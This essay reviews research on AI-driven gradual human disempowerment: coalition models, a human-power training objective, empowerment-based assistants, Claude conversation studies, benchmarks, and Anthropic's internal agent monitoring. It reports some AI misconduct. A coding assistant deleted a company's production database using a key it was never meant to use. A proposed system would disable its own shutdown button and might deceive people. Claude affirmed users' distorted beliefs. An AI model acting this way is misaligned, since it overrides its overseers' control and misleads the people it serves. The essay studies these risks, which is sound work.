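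People can also lose all their influence without reaching the end state. If five different and independent AI systems sit on the appeals board, it has ten minimal coalitions of three, as the human board did. It is no closer to the end state by the number and size of its coalitions, but no human has a say. A country whose agencies all ran on different AI systems would be in the same position. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* allows for both outcomes, with power either gathering in a small group of people or spreading away from humans. The end state is therefore a poor target for monitoring on its own, because it is defined by concentration of power, which gradual disempowerment may not involve.

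Moon and Boudreaux call the end state a "point of irreversibility", although in their summary elsewhere they say only that shifts in power could become irreversible past some point. The definition supports a narrower conclusion. If "all choices" includes the choice of who decides, nobody can change the arrangement under its own rules unless everyone in the one minimal coalition agrees. When that coalition contains both humans and AI systems, neither group can change the rules without the other. But its members can still agree to share power, or outsiders can overthrow them, and both have happened to English monarchs.

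Boudreaux's reasons for expecting permanence concern AI systems and institutions, not the structure of coalitions. AI systems in control would have to hand power back, and might not. People who had come to depend on them might lack the skill to take over. Removing AI from so many connected institutions would be costly and complex. These reasons are plausible, and the last two apply long before the end state. The benefits office would struggle to replace 98 officials whether or not one coalition controlled the rest of the country. But testing these reasons requires evidence about retraining, costs and institutional change.

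### What the recommendations would require

Moon and Boudreaux make four recommendations. Researchers should develop agency evaluations, which would measure when an AI system reduces the number of humans in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes or shapes the options that reach people. Policymakers should consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. Organisations and governments should track the composition of decisive coalitions over many years. Organisations should also test whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to.

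An agency evaluation differs from a test of a model's abilities because the same model can have opposite effects in different settings. A system that summarises evidence for five board members may leave their power intact, but if it also selects the remedies, it can determine the outcome. An evaluator would need to know who takes part in a decision, what the voting rule is, who draws up the options and who can change any of these. In June 2026, RAND was developing "agency audits" that governments and companies could use to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. The interview also mentions simpler trends to watch, including how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks an AI system covers.

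An official list of roles may not be enough for such an audit. The Washington Stand's *When the Machine Decides* (2026), a commentary on the RAND report, describes an incident in April 2026 at a company called PocketOS. An AI software assistant ran into a login error, found an access key in an unrelated file and deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds. No human approved any step. The assistant had no official say in whether to keep the data, but it was a decisive coalition of one because it could delete the data by itself. To anticipate this, an auditor would have to examine what each system can technically do, including with keys it was never meant to use.

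A participation threshold could mean two things. One version requires at least one human in every decisive coalition, so that AI systems can never act alone. The other requires at least one decisive coalition made up entirely of humans, so that people can act without the AI systems. Under majority rule on a board of five, both versions allow up to two AI members. If decisions must be unanimous, a single AI member satisfies the first version but violates the second, because the four humans can't pass anything without the AI's vote, though they can still block any decision.

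Neither version prevents one person from holding all the power, so a threshold would also need a minimum number of humans. Even then, an agency could comply by appointing people who approve whatever they see. Competition would also create pressure to weaken the threshold, because a board that keeps three people costs more than a board of five AI systems.

Monitoring over time requires less of an institution than a threshold does, because the institution doesn't have to keep anyone in a deciding role. Mainly, someone has to define the decisions worth tracking and keep the definitions stable. If the benefits office merged its appeals board with the housing agency's, for instance, the number of coalitions would change even if people had as much say as before. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could include coalition composition among its measures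 of AI risk, alongside reliability and security.

Testing reversibility would produce the most direct evidence about permanence. Reversal depends on trained people, institutional knowledge and working procedures for deliberation, which all cost money even when unused. As an exercise, the benefits office could have people decide 500 claims without the software. At 24 minutes each, that takes 200 hours, or five officials for a week. The office now has two, so it would learn in the first week that it couldn't staff even a twentieth of its normal work. Repeating the exercise each year would show whether recovery was becoming slower and more expensive, which the coalition metrics cannot measure.

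Robert Maginnis of the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian organisation, goes further than RAND in his commentary for The Washington Stand. He presents permanent loss as the report's "most sobering finding" and wants enforceable minimum thresholds, which he says RAND specifically recommends. RAND says only that policymakers should consider minimum requirements and that the standards agency could measure composition. Maginnis's examples include bank algorithms that decide loans and hospital systems that rank patients, both of which can displace human judgement even when a person signs the form. These examples make the pathways easier to recognise, but he doesn't identify the decisive coalitions in either case or measure how they have changed.

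## Training AI to preserve human power: Heitzig and Potham's objective

People can learn from a falling ResQu score or a shrinking coalition that they are losing influence, but someone still has to act on that information. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose an AI system whose only goal is to preserve human power. Jobst Heitzig works at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham is an independent researcher. Their system would favour actions that leave people able to achieve a wide range of goals, now and later, without trying to find out which goals they have.

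### Empowerment in bits

The idea builds on a measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. They defined an agent's empowerment as

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(a; s')$$

where a is a sequence of actions, s′ is the state of the world afterwards, and I is the mutual information between them. The maximum covers every way of choosing the actions. Engineers call this quantity channel capacity, because it is also the most information that a noisy line can carry. A person with four buttons that each open a different door has 2 bits of empowerment. If all four buttons open the same door, she has none.

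In 2017 Christoph Salge and Polani suggested replacing the three laws of robotics with human empowerment. A robot that follows this principle doesn't need to know what people want. But Heitzig and Potham object that channel capacity isn't clearly connected to achieving goals. Suppose one button leads to outcome 1 or 2 with equal chance, and another leads to outcome 3 or 4. The channel capacity is 1 bit, the same as for two buttons that each produce one certain outcome, yet the person can't secure any particular outcome. Channel capacity also assumes that people use their available actions ideally. A robot that maximised it would offer people as many options as possible, even if they could no longer find the one they wanted.

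### The power of one person

Heitzig and Potham start from goals. A goal is any set of situations that a person might want, for example all those in which the benefits office pays her claim. Her capability to attain goal g from situation s is

$$C_h^g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\, C_h^g(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and 0 if events end without the goal. Here h is the person, s′ is the next situation, 𝔼 is an average over what might happen, and γₕ is a number below 1 that discounts delay. C is therefore the probability that she would reach the goal if she pursued it, reduced a little for every step it takes. The average relies on a model of how she would behave if she had that goal, including the mistakes she would make.

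Under the axioms behind this formula, capability must be 0 only when the goal is out of reach and 1 only when the person has attained it. Until she attains the goal, her capability must rise with her capability at the next step. Many formulas meet these conditions, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest for practical reasons.

Her individual power combines her capabilities for all possible goals:

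$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The parameter ζ sets how much reliability matters. With ζ = 2, two goals that she can attain for certain give log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit. Four goals that she can each attain half the time give log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits. The metric therefore distinguishes the two pairs of buttons that channel capacity rates equally. (These sums ignore delay and any goal she has already attained.)

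The axioms constrain this formula more tightly. Every goal must count the same, and an unreachable goal must add nothing. Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, which forces ζ above 1. Delaying all goals equally must not change which of two situations gives a person more power, and the bits of power from two unrelated sets of choices must add up. Heitzig and Potham prove that only the formula above satisfies all these axioms. They choose ζ = 2 for its symmetry. Someone who fully controls which of k outcomes happens then has log₂ k bits of power, and someone who faces pure chance has minus log₂ k.

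The metric also avoids ResQu's problem with the official who tosses a coin. She succeeds half the time whether she wants to grant a claim or refuse it, so her power over the claim is log₂(2 × ¼), or −1 bit. An official who reliably gets the decision she wants has 1 bit. Two officials who confirm every recommendation could also get different scores if one would reject a bad recommendation and the other no longer reads them. But their scores will reflect this difference only if the behaviour model correctly predicts what each would do, which can't be determined from their records.

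Giving every goal equal weight creates a different problem, because trivial choices then count as power. If the list of goals distinguishes eight wordings of a refusal letter, a claimant who can choose the wording but can never get paid has 3 bits of power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others. They offer a version that treats every possible state of the world as a goal, but the result then depends on how finely the designers divide the world into states.

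### The power of everyone, over time

The total power of all people at one moment is

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The less power a person has, the more they add to the sum, so a larger sum means less total power. Suppose two people have 1 bit of power each and the inequality parameter ξ is 1. Each adds ½, so the sum is 1 and the total is 0. If one of them falls to 0 bits, she adds 1. The other still adds more than zero however powerful he becomes, so the sum exceeds 1 and the total is negative, which means his gains can't offset her loss.

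This protection comes from axioms that Heitzig and Potham admit may seem extreme. The axioms require that transferring power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, and that adding an all-powerful person leaves it unchanged. Heitzig and Potham defend them by appealing to minimal individual rights.

The protection is weaker when more people are involved. If three claimants have 1 bit each, the total rises when one loses her last choice and the other two get five options each. Heitzig and Potham prove that the guarantee holds against gains for k other people, each starting with 1 bit, if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting each of 10,000 claimants against gains for all the others requires a ξ of about 13.3. The total also falls whenever the population grows, because each new person adds a negative term. This doesn't arise in the model, which fixes the set of people, but Heitzig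 and Potham expect problems of population ethics, and of who counts as human, in very large settings.

The formula measures each person separately and averages over the goals that everyone else might have. It would therefore give little weight to a hundred officials' ability to block a minister's unfair rule if they could do so only by acting together. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest that one could measure groups' power the same way, which would bring their metric closer to RAND's coalition model.

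To compare whole futures, they define long-term power as

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}$$

The discount γᵣ gives earlier periods more weight, η penalises uneven power over time, and ρ penalises uncertainty about which future will happen. With η and ρ at 1 and no discount, a total power of 1 in each of two periods gives L = 0, while 2 in one period and 0 in the other gives −0.32, so steady power scores higher. The axioms would also permit formulas that ignore or reward unevenness and risk, but Heitzig and Potham rule those out because of the behaviour they want from the system.

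The system then chooses action a with a probability proportional to

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}\, 2^{-L(s')}\Big)^{-\beta_r}$$

The system follows a "soft" policy, which favours better actions without always taking the best. If two actions differ by one bit of long-term power, the system takes the better one 2^βᵣ times as often, or 32 times as often when βᵣ is 5. This is a precaution because the metric almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and a system that maximised it might sacrifice them.

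### Menus, confirmations and commitments

Heitzig and Potham work out how such a system would behave in a few very simple situations. In one, it chooses how many options to offer a person who makes mistakes. The best number is about (e^βₕ − 1)/(ζ − 1), where βₕ measures how reliably she picks what she wants. If βₕ is 2, she is about seven times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other single option. If ζ is also 2, the system would offer her six options. She would then get what she wants 60 per cent of the time and have 1.1 bits of power. With 50 options, she would succeed 13 per cent of the time, and her power would be slightly negative.

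The system also asks for confirmation in case the person gave a command by mistake. In the example, she makes an error 10 per cent of the time and γₕ is 0.99. If the system obeys her first command, her capability is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once, her capability rises to 0.96, because most mistakes send her back to the start instead of taking effect. A second confirmation lowers it slightly, because she has more chances to make a mistake and waits longer. The system would therefore ask an official who is about to stop someone's benefits to confirm only once.

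Binding commitments can raise human power too, because people plan better when they know how an AI system will react. Heitzig and Potham prove that, with a single, perfectly rational person, the system can do no better than commit in advance to the policy it would have followed anyway. In practice, it might label its buttons accurately or commit to responding to certain commands in certain ways. It could then work much like an ordinary assistant that follows instructions, but without inferring what its user wants.

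### A system that protects itself

The proposal's least reassuring result is that the system would not always let a person switch it off. Suppose she has more power, measured in bits, while the system helps her. A pause button gives her an extra bit because she can decide whether the system runs, and a button that destroys it gives her another. Heitzig and Potham find that, in most cases, the system would enable the pause button but disable the destroy button, because a pause is temporary and destruction would end its help permanently. If its help is valuable enough, or if it expects her to pause it often, it would disable both.

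In Heitzig and Potham's simulation, the system's help raises the human's power from 90 to 100 bits, and the system leaves the pause button enabled only if it expects her to pause it in fewer than about 1 step in 11. That limit may be far too high, because the proof raises the number of bits to a negative power, whereas the formula for L puts the bits in the exponent. With the formula as stated, and ξ and η set to 1, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. Even if the system's help added only 3 bits, the formula would give a limit of about 1 in 7.

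The gap between y and x tends to grow as people delegate more. While the benefits office still has 100 officials, pausing the software does claimants little harm. Once 98 of them have left, a pause stops payments, so the same objective gives the system a stronger reason to disable the button. A system built to prevent disempowerment could therefore make the office permanently dependent on it.

Heitzig and Potham reply that such behaviour occurs only when it increases measured human power, so it may not be undesirable. But people most need an off switch when the measurement is wrong, and a system that overrated its own usefulness would disable the switch for that reason. Heitzig and Potham also warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of the world and of human behaviour, and they call for independent attempts to break the approach.

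Heitzig and Potham also suggest a partial remedy: making the system assume that it will eventually stop working or start to act against people. This would give it a reason to keep some officials' skills in use. They have not shown how high the assumed failure rate would need to be, or whether the system would then allow people to switch it off.

Heitzig and Potham also concede that the system might deceive people about each other if accurate beliefs would leave everyone less able to reach their goals. For instance, if claimants would join a mutual-aid fund only when they thought most of their neighbours had joined, the system could exaggerate the number of members. Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the system predicts. Without this penalty, the objective permits an AI system to manage public opinion for people's own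 good, even though human control over culture is one of the things gradual disempowerment threatens.

The objective also does not account for the power the AI system gains for itself. If the system shares all its research findings but people can understand only some of them, human power rises, and the system's power rises faster. The score could then improve every year while people's share of influence shrank. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether the system's faster gain is a problem.

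### Proofs, algorithms and one locked door

Some of the proofs show which formulas satisfy the axioms, and these are only as persuasive as the axioms. The others describe the system's behaviour in very simple situations with a single person. In every case, the system starts with a model of how people behave. Heitzig and Potham's other claims, such as that the system would follow social norms and usually divide resources equally, are hypotheses that they support with informal arguments.

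The algorithms come from an earlier version of the theory, in Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). For small worlds, Heitzig and Potham compute the metric exactly by working backwards from the final states. For larger worlds, they propose learning in two phases. The system first learns how each person would pursue each possible goal, assuming that the person expects the worst action the system has not ruled out. This assumption is deliberately unrealistic, to reward the system for making commitments. The system then holds this behaviour model fixed while it learns people's power and its own policy together. Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to settle on a stable answer but are less sure about the second, because the system's policy and people's power each depend on the other.

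They tested the method in a small grid where a locked door separates one simulated person from a green square she wants to reach. The robot had no information about her goal and treated every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. This shows that the objective can produce a helpful sequence of actions that nobody specified. But with only one person in the grid, the experiment could not test the protections against inequality that set this objective apart from earlier ones. A companion paper on large-scale estimation and empirical tests, promised in the 2026 paper, had apparently not appeared by October 2026.

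### Assistants that empower their users

Other researchers have trained assistants on simpler measures of empowerment. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) rewarded an assistant for increasing a person's ability to affect her surroundings, so that it would clear a path for her instead of carrying her to a destination it had guessed. This worked better than inferring the person's goal when the assistant's list of possible goals was long or wrong, but worse when the list was short and correct.

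In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) replaced channel capacity with "effective empowerment", the mutual information between a person's actual actions and later states. Because an assistant can estimate this from observed behaviour, they were able to train one for Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. They also proved that, over a long enough horizon, more effective empowerment guarantees people a higher minimum average reward. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states and that every state is reachable.

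Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained coding assistants to write only the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. For each training example, a language model estimated how likely the next stretch of code was, and the assistant learned to write the longest stretch whose likelihood stayed above a threshold. In a blind test, 18 people used this assistant and a standard one for 15 minutes each, and 78 per cent said they would rather use the first. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the standard assistant's, and later deleted less of the code they had accepted from it.

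These results show that people like an assistant that stops at the right time, but not that the programmers had more control over the finished program, because the training measures predictability. Predictability sets only a rough upper limit on empowerment, and predictable decisions can still matter. Ellis and colleagues expect that such assistants could eventually take an action automatically whenever a person would predictably take it. An official at the benefits office who confirms 99 in 100 recommendations is very predictable, so an assistant trained this way to empower her might instead take over her job.

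Helping one person can also leave another worse off. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in random five-by-five grids with movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if she had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

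| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each figure is the share of 100 grids in which the bystander lost any empowerment. In some grids, the assistant stood on the square she was trying to reach. In others, she started in a corner behind a box and the assistant left her there, since freeing her did nothing for the user. Assistants that inferred goals disempowered her in nearly every grid where they could freeze her, possibly because this kept her from getting in the way of the user's goal. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm, so the choice of objective matters as well as the assistant's abilities.

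Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 grids where the ordinary empowering assistant had harmed the bystander, this raised her empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. A plain sum still lets one person's gains offset another's losses. Heitzig and Potham's formula limits this, but nobody seems to have tried it in a grid with two people.

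### Rival firms with rival systems

Heitzig and Potham's model has a single AI system that counts everyone equally. A firm would usually have little reason to buy a system that gave its customers and competitors the same weight as its owners. If firms instead buy systems that empower only their users, everyone else becomes a bystander. For example, a claimant's assistant might reserve every early hearing at the benefits office in case its user needs one, and other claimants would have to wait. Yang and colleagues tested one assistant at a time, so their results don't show whether a second assistant working for the bystander would restore the balance or just block the user in return.

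One variant in Heitzig and Potham's appendix is better suited to a market. The system works for its owner, so a firm could sell it, but it may take only actions that are not expected to reduce total human power in the long run. The firm would still lose business to an unconstrained rival whenever the profitable action was forbidden, so the constraint would probably have to be required by law. An inspector would then have to check the system's model of the world and its list of human goals, because a firm could choose a model and list that made the system appear to comply.

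Small losses are another difficulty. Suppose replacing one more clerk with software lowers long-term human power by 0.001 bits. With βᵣ at 5, a system following the soft policy would be only 1.003 times as likely to keep the clerk as to replace them. If a thousand firms each replaced one clerk, the losses could add up to a whole bit. Raising βᵣ would make each system more sensitive to small losses, but it would also remove the precaution against errors in the metric. The stricter rule forbids even tiny reductions, provided the system can detect them. But a system that predicts every other firm will replace its clerks anyway may calculate that keeping its own firm's clerks would preserve almost nobody's power.

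## Tracking delegation in real use: conversation data, benchmarks and indices

ResQu scores, coalition counts and Heitzig and Potham's power metric all depend on information that few institutions record. But AI companies already hold detailed data on how people use their products, and some publish summaries. These summaries show how much people delegate, but less clearly whether anyone has lost influence.

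The benefits office shows why. Use is the share of claims that pass through the AI system. It reaches 100 per cent at the first step, when the software starts summarising files and writing letters, and stays there while the number of officials falls from 50 to 2. A regulator who tracked only use would have seen no change while the officials lost control. Reliance is how badly the office would cope without the software, and it grows at every step. Lost influence means people can no longer change what the office does. Reliance can lead to lost influence but is not the same thing. A hospital relies completely on electricity, yet the power company has no say in who gets treated.

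### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the AI company Anthropic's assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic wrote it with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who both co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They looked for "situational disempowerment". People are situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland (reality distortion). It might pressure her into putting jobs ahead of wildlife, although she cares more about wildlife (value judgement distortion). Or it might write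 a public comment for her that misstates her position (action distortion).

By this definition, losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see, judge or act well, so someone who can navigate by satellite but not by the stars is no worse off. Deferring to an adviser doesn't count by itself.

A transcript seldom reveals what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That control creates a potential for disempowerment even if the doctor never abuses it.

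Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For actions, a case is moderate if the user regularly hands over significant individual decisions, and severe if the user hands over many decisions across different parts of life. Opus also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. Finally, it summarised what had happened, and software grouped similar summaries so that the researchers could describe patterns without publishing anyone's conversation.

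More than 95 per cent of the classifier's ratings were within one severity level of human ratings. This is a loose test on a four-point scale, because a classifier that rated everything "mild" would miss by more than one level only on severe cases. The initial filter also excluded about a tenth of the conversations that should have passed. The researchers say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

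Reality distortion was the most common kind of severe potential, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. The other two kinds each occurred in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability.

Including moderate cases, the rate was about 8 per cent for conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 per cent for those on health and on society and culture. It was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations.

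The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users had apparently adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 per cent, they had apparently acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These rates are probably underestimates, because users who regret taking advice may never come back to say so.

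Claude most often agreed emphatically with what users already suspected, and rarely invented the falsehoods itself. Users built on its agreement, so their claims tended to grow as the conversation went on. Conversations in which users asked for moral verdicts or ready-made messages changed less as they went on. These users asked one question after another, and few of them challenged the answers.

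### Rising rates and approving users

The researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Conversations on high-risk subjects became more common, but that can't explain the whole increase, because the share also rose within those subjects.

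The increase may still reflect a change in who gives ratings more than a change in how people use Claude. As models improve, fewer users click thumbs down because of a basic failure, so other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the rated sample. Users may also have become more willing to talk about personal problems. The rise roughly coincided with the release of the Claude 4 models, but it happened over several months, and the researchers don't attribute it to any single cause.

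Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. Their ratings were also above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Ratings fell well below average only when users had apparently acted against their values or accepted a judgement that was not their own, and users often expressed regret in those conversations.

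This matters because companies use ratings to train their models. To test the effect, the researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited a disempowering answer and generated 32 answers to each. They then used a preference model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, to select the best answer to each prompt. The selected answers were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. Ordinary training of this kind may therefore not make the problem much worse, but it doesn't fix it.

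### From one conversation to a whole society

The study links these conversations to gradual disempowerment by predicting that people with AI assistants will outcompete people working alone. If the assistants distort their users' beliefs and judgements, the work of these human-AI teams will reflect values that people working alone would not have expressed. The teams will still win because they are faster or cheaper, so a growing share of important work will reflect values that nobody chose. The effects can also build up over one person's life, as acting on a distorted belief leads to situations that the person would otherwise have avoided.

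The data support only one step of this argument, that assistants sometimes put users' beliefs or actions at risk of distortion. They come from single conversations, so they can't show whether effects build up over time. The rates are highest in conversations about private life, whereas the argument is about economically and culturally important work. The data cover people who chat with Claude directly, not organizations that build it into their own systems, as the benefits office would.

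The researchers acknowledge that gradual disempowerment can also happen without situational disempowerment. The two remaining officials at the benefits office could understand the software perfectly, hold firmly to their own values and act on them, but still read only one file in fifty.

### Testing the assistants

Conversation data reflect both the assistant and the people who choose to use it. A benchmark separates the two by putting the same questions to every model. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by acting in one's environment, and tests six kinds of behaviour that might support it.

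| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score of 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of an ordinary benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a paragraph full of facts | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer | 39.2% |
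| Encourage learning | Asks for help towards an answer without being given it | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the model to be, for example, a romantic partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

For each of the six behaviours, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate tests from human-written instructions and examples, then scored their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000. Software sorted these into 500 groups by similarity and took the most typical test from each, which left 500 tests per behaviour and 3,000 in total.

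Another OpenAI model, o3, graded the answers, starting each at ten points and deducting some for each listed fault. In one test, a statistics student asks for help understanding why a measure of fit keeps falling as she adds variables, but doesn't want a direct explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked her what the measure penalises, suggested an experiment and scored ten, while Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer and scored zero.

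No company's models did well on every measure. Anthropic's were the most supportive overall and scored 59.5 per cent on deferring decisions, compared with 17.8 per cent for xAI's. But they were the worst at avoiding value manipulation, scoring 25.1 per cent to Meta's 56.2. Respecting a user's odd priorities can conflict with resisting a user's request, so a single total would hide much of this variation.

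Newer models were not reliably better. Twelve of the older models scored below 10 per cent on asking clarifying questions, while GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored above 60. But on maintaining social boundaries, such as declining to be a user's partner, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5 per cent and the later Claude Sonnet 4 only 12.7. An AI company can evidently build a model with this behaviour and not preserve it in a later one.

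When asked to make a life decision for a user, a model typically expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. In the benefits office, an AI system that did this would be recommending rather than drafting. The benchmark doesn't test whether the person still thinks about the choice afterwards. It uses only single exchanges in English. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as a target.

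The heavy use of AI to judge AI is a more awkward problem. The models that wrote and graded the tests were also among the 25 tested, so o3 graded its own answers. Sturgeon and colleagues had three other models regrade the answers of 20 of the 25 models. Agreement between pairs of graders was between 0.72 and 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the graders ranked the models in nearly the same order. The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on o3. But the graders could all make the same mistakes about what supports human agency, and their agreement would not reveal it.

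To check this, 468 people assessed 900 of the answers, about five people per answer. Agreement between o3 and the average human score was 0.58, while a typical person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. Sturgeon and colleagues take this as support for the AI grader. The results also show that people disagree widely about what an agency-supporting answer looks like, which leaves no shared standard for validating any grader and makes validation hard.

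### Delegation inside an AI company

Anthropic also publishes an Economic Index, which separates automation, where a user hands over a task, from augmentation, where the user and Claude work on it together. In September 2025, Anthropic reported automation in 77 per cent of business uses through its API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software, and in about 50 per cent of uses on Claude.ai, its chat service. In the January 2026 edition, automation again dominated API use, while augmentation made up just over half of use on Claude.ai.

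The split shows that businesses hand over whole tasks more readily than individuals do, but not what they do with the results. If the benefits office sent Claude a file and got back a finished letter, the exchange would probably count as automation whether an official then decided the claim herself or never looked at it.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, comes closer to measuring who does what. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that rates how far AI automates a task, from 0 to 5. Epoch AI's own list applies the scale to more than sixty tasks in AI research and development. Raj explains the upper levels in *AI is now building AI*. At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. At level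 5 no human is involved.

Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 (Claude collaborates) or level 4 (Claude leads), so Claude collaborated on at least 64 per cent. None of the work measured had reached level 5.

This index would have shown the changes at the benefits office that a count of use misses, because the last arrangement, in which the software decides unless someone objects, fits level 4. But level 4 covers both a supervisor who reads every result and one who reads one in fifty, because "leads" describes what the AI does and doesn't specify how much the human could or would change.

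A further weakness is that Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the ratings were based on internal records, including Slack messages. If Claude tends to overstate its part in a project, the ratings are too high. If a newer version of Claude reads the same records differently, the trend could change without any change in the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent is probably too large to be only an artefact of the rating method, but nobody outside the company can check how much of the rise is due to it.

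Anthropic's figures on monitoring are more informative about human influence. About 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any time in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about 1 in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a human. People see more than these 50, because staff also supervise agents as part of their own work. But the published figures don't include how often staff reject or redirect what the agents produce, which we would need to know to judge whether humans still direct the research.

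METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with Anthropic's internal data and staff from August to October 2026. In its November report, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers remained in control and used AI mostly as an assistant. People can evidently stay in control, at least for a time, while using AI heavily and rapidly delegating more to it.

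Staff surveys cannot easily replace internal records. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

Anthropic gave METR access but had the right to redact its report, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how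 to go faster. Competition therefore limits even measurement, which is a much smaller burden on a company than keeping people in charge.

### Indicators for a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues propose economy-wide indicators, such as AI's share of GDP and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. Both lack an established data series and would be hard to define.

Cheap AI could take over a great many decisions while adding little to AI's measured contribution to GDP. Suppose each official at the benefits office costs 50,000 a year and the software costs 100,000. National accounts generally value free public services at what they cost to provide, so the office contributes 5 million to GDP with 100 officials, and 200,000 with two officials and the software. The software now decides 98 per cent of claims without human judgement, but AI's contribution to GDP has risen by only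 100,000, a fiftieth of what the office used to contribute.

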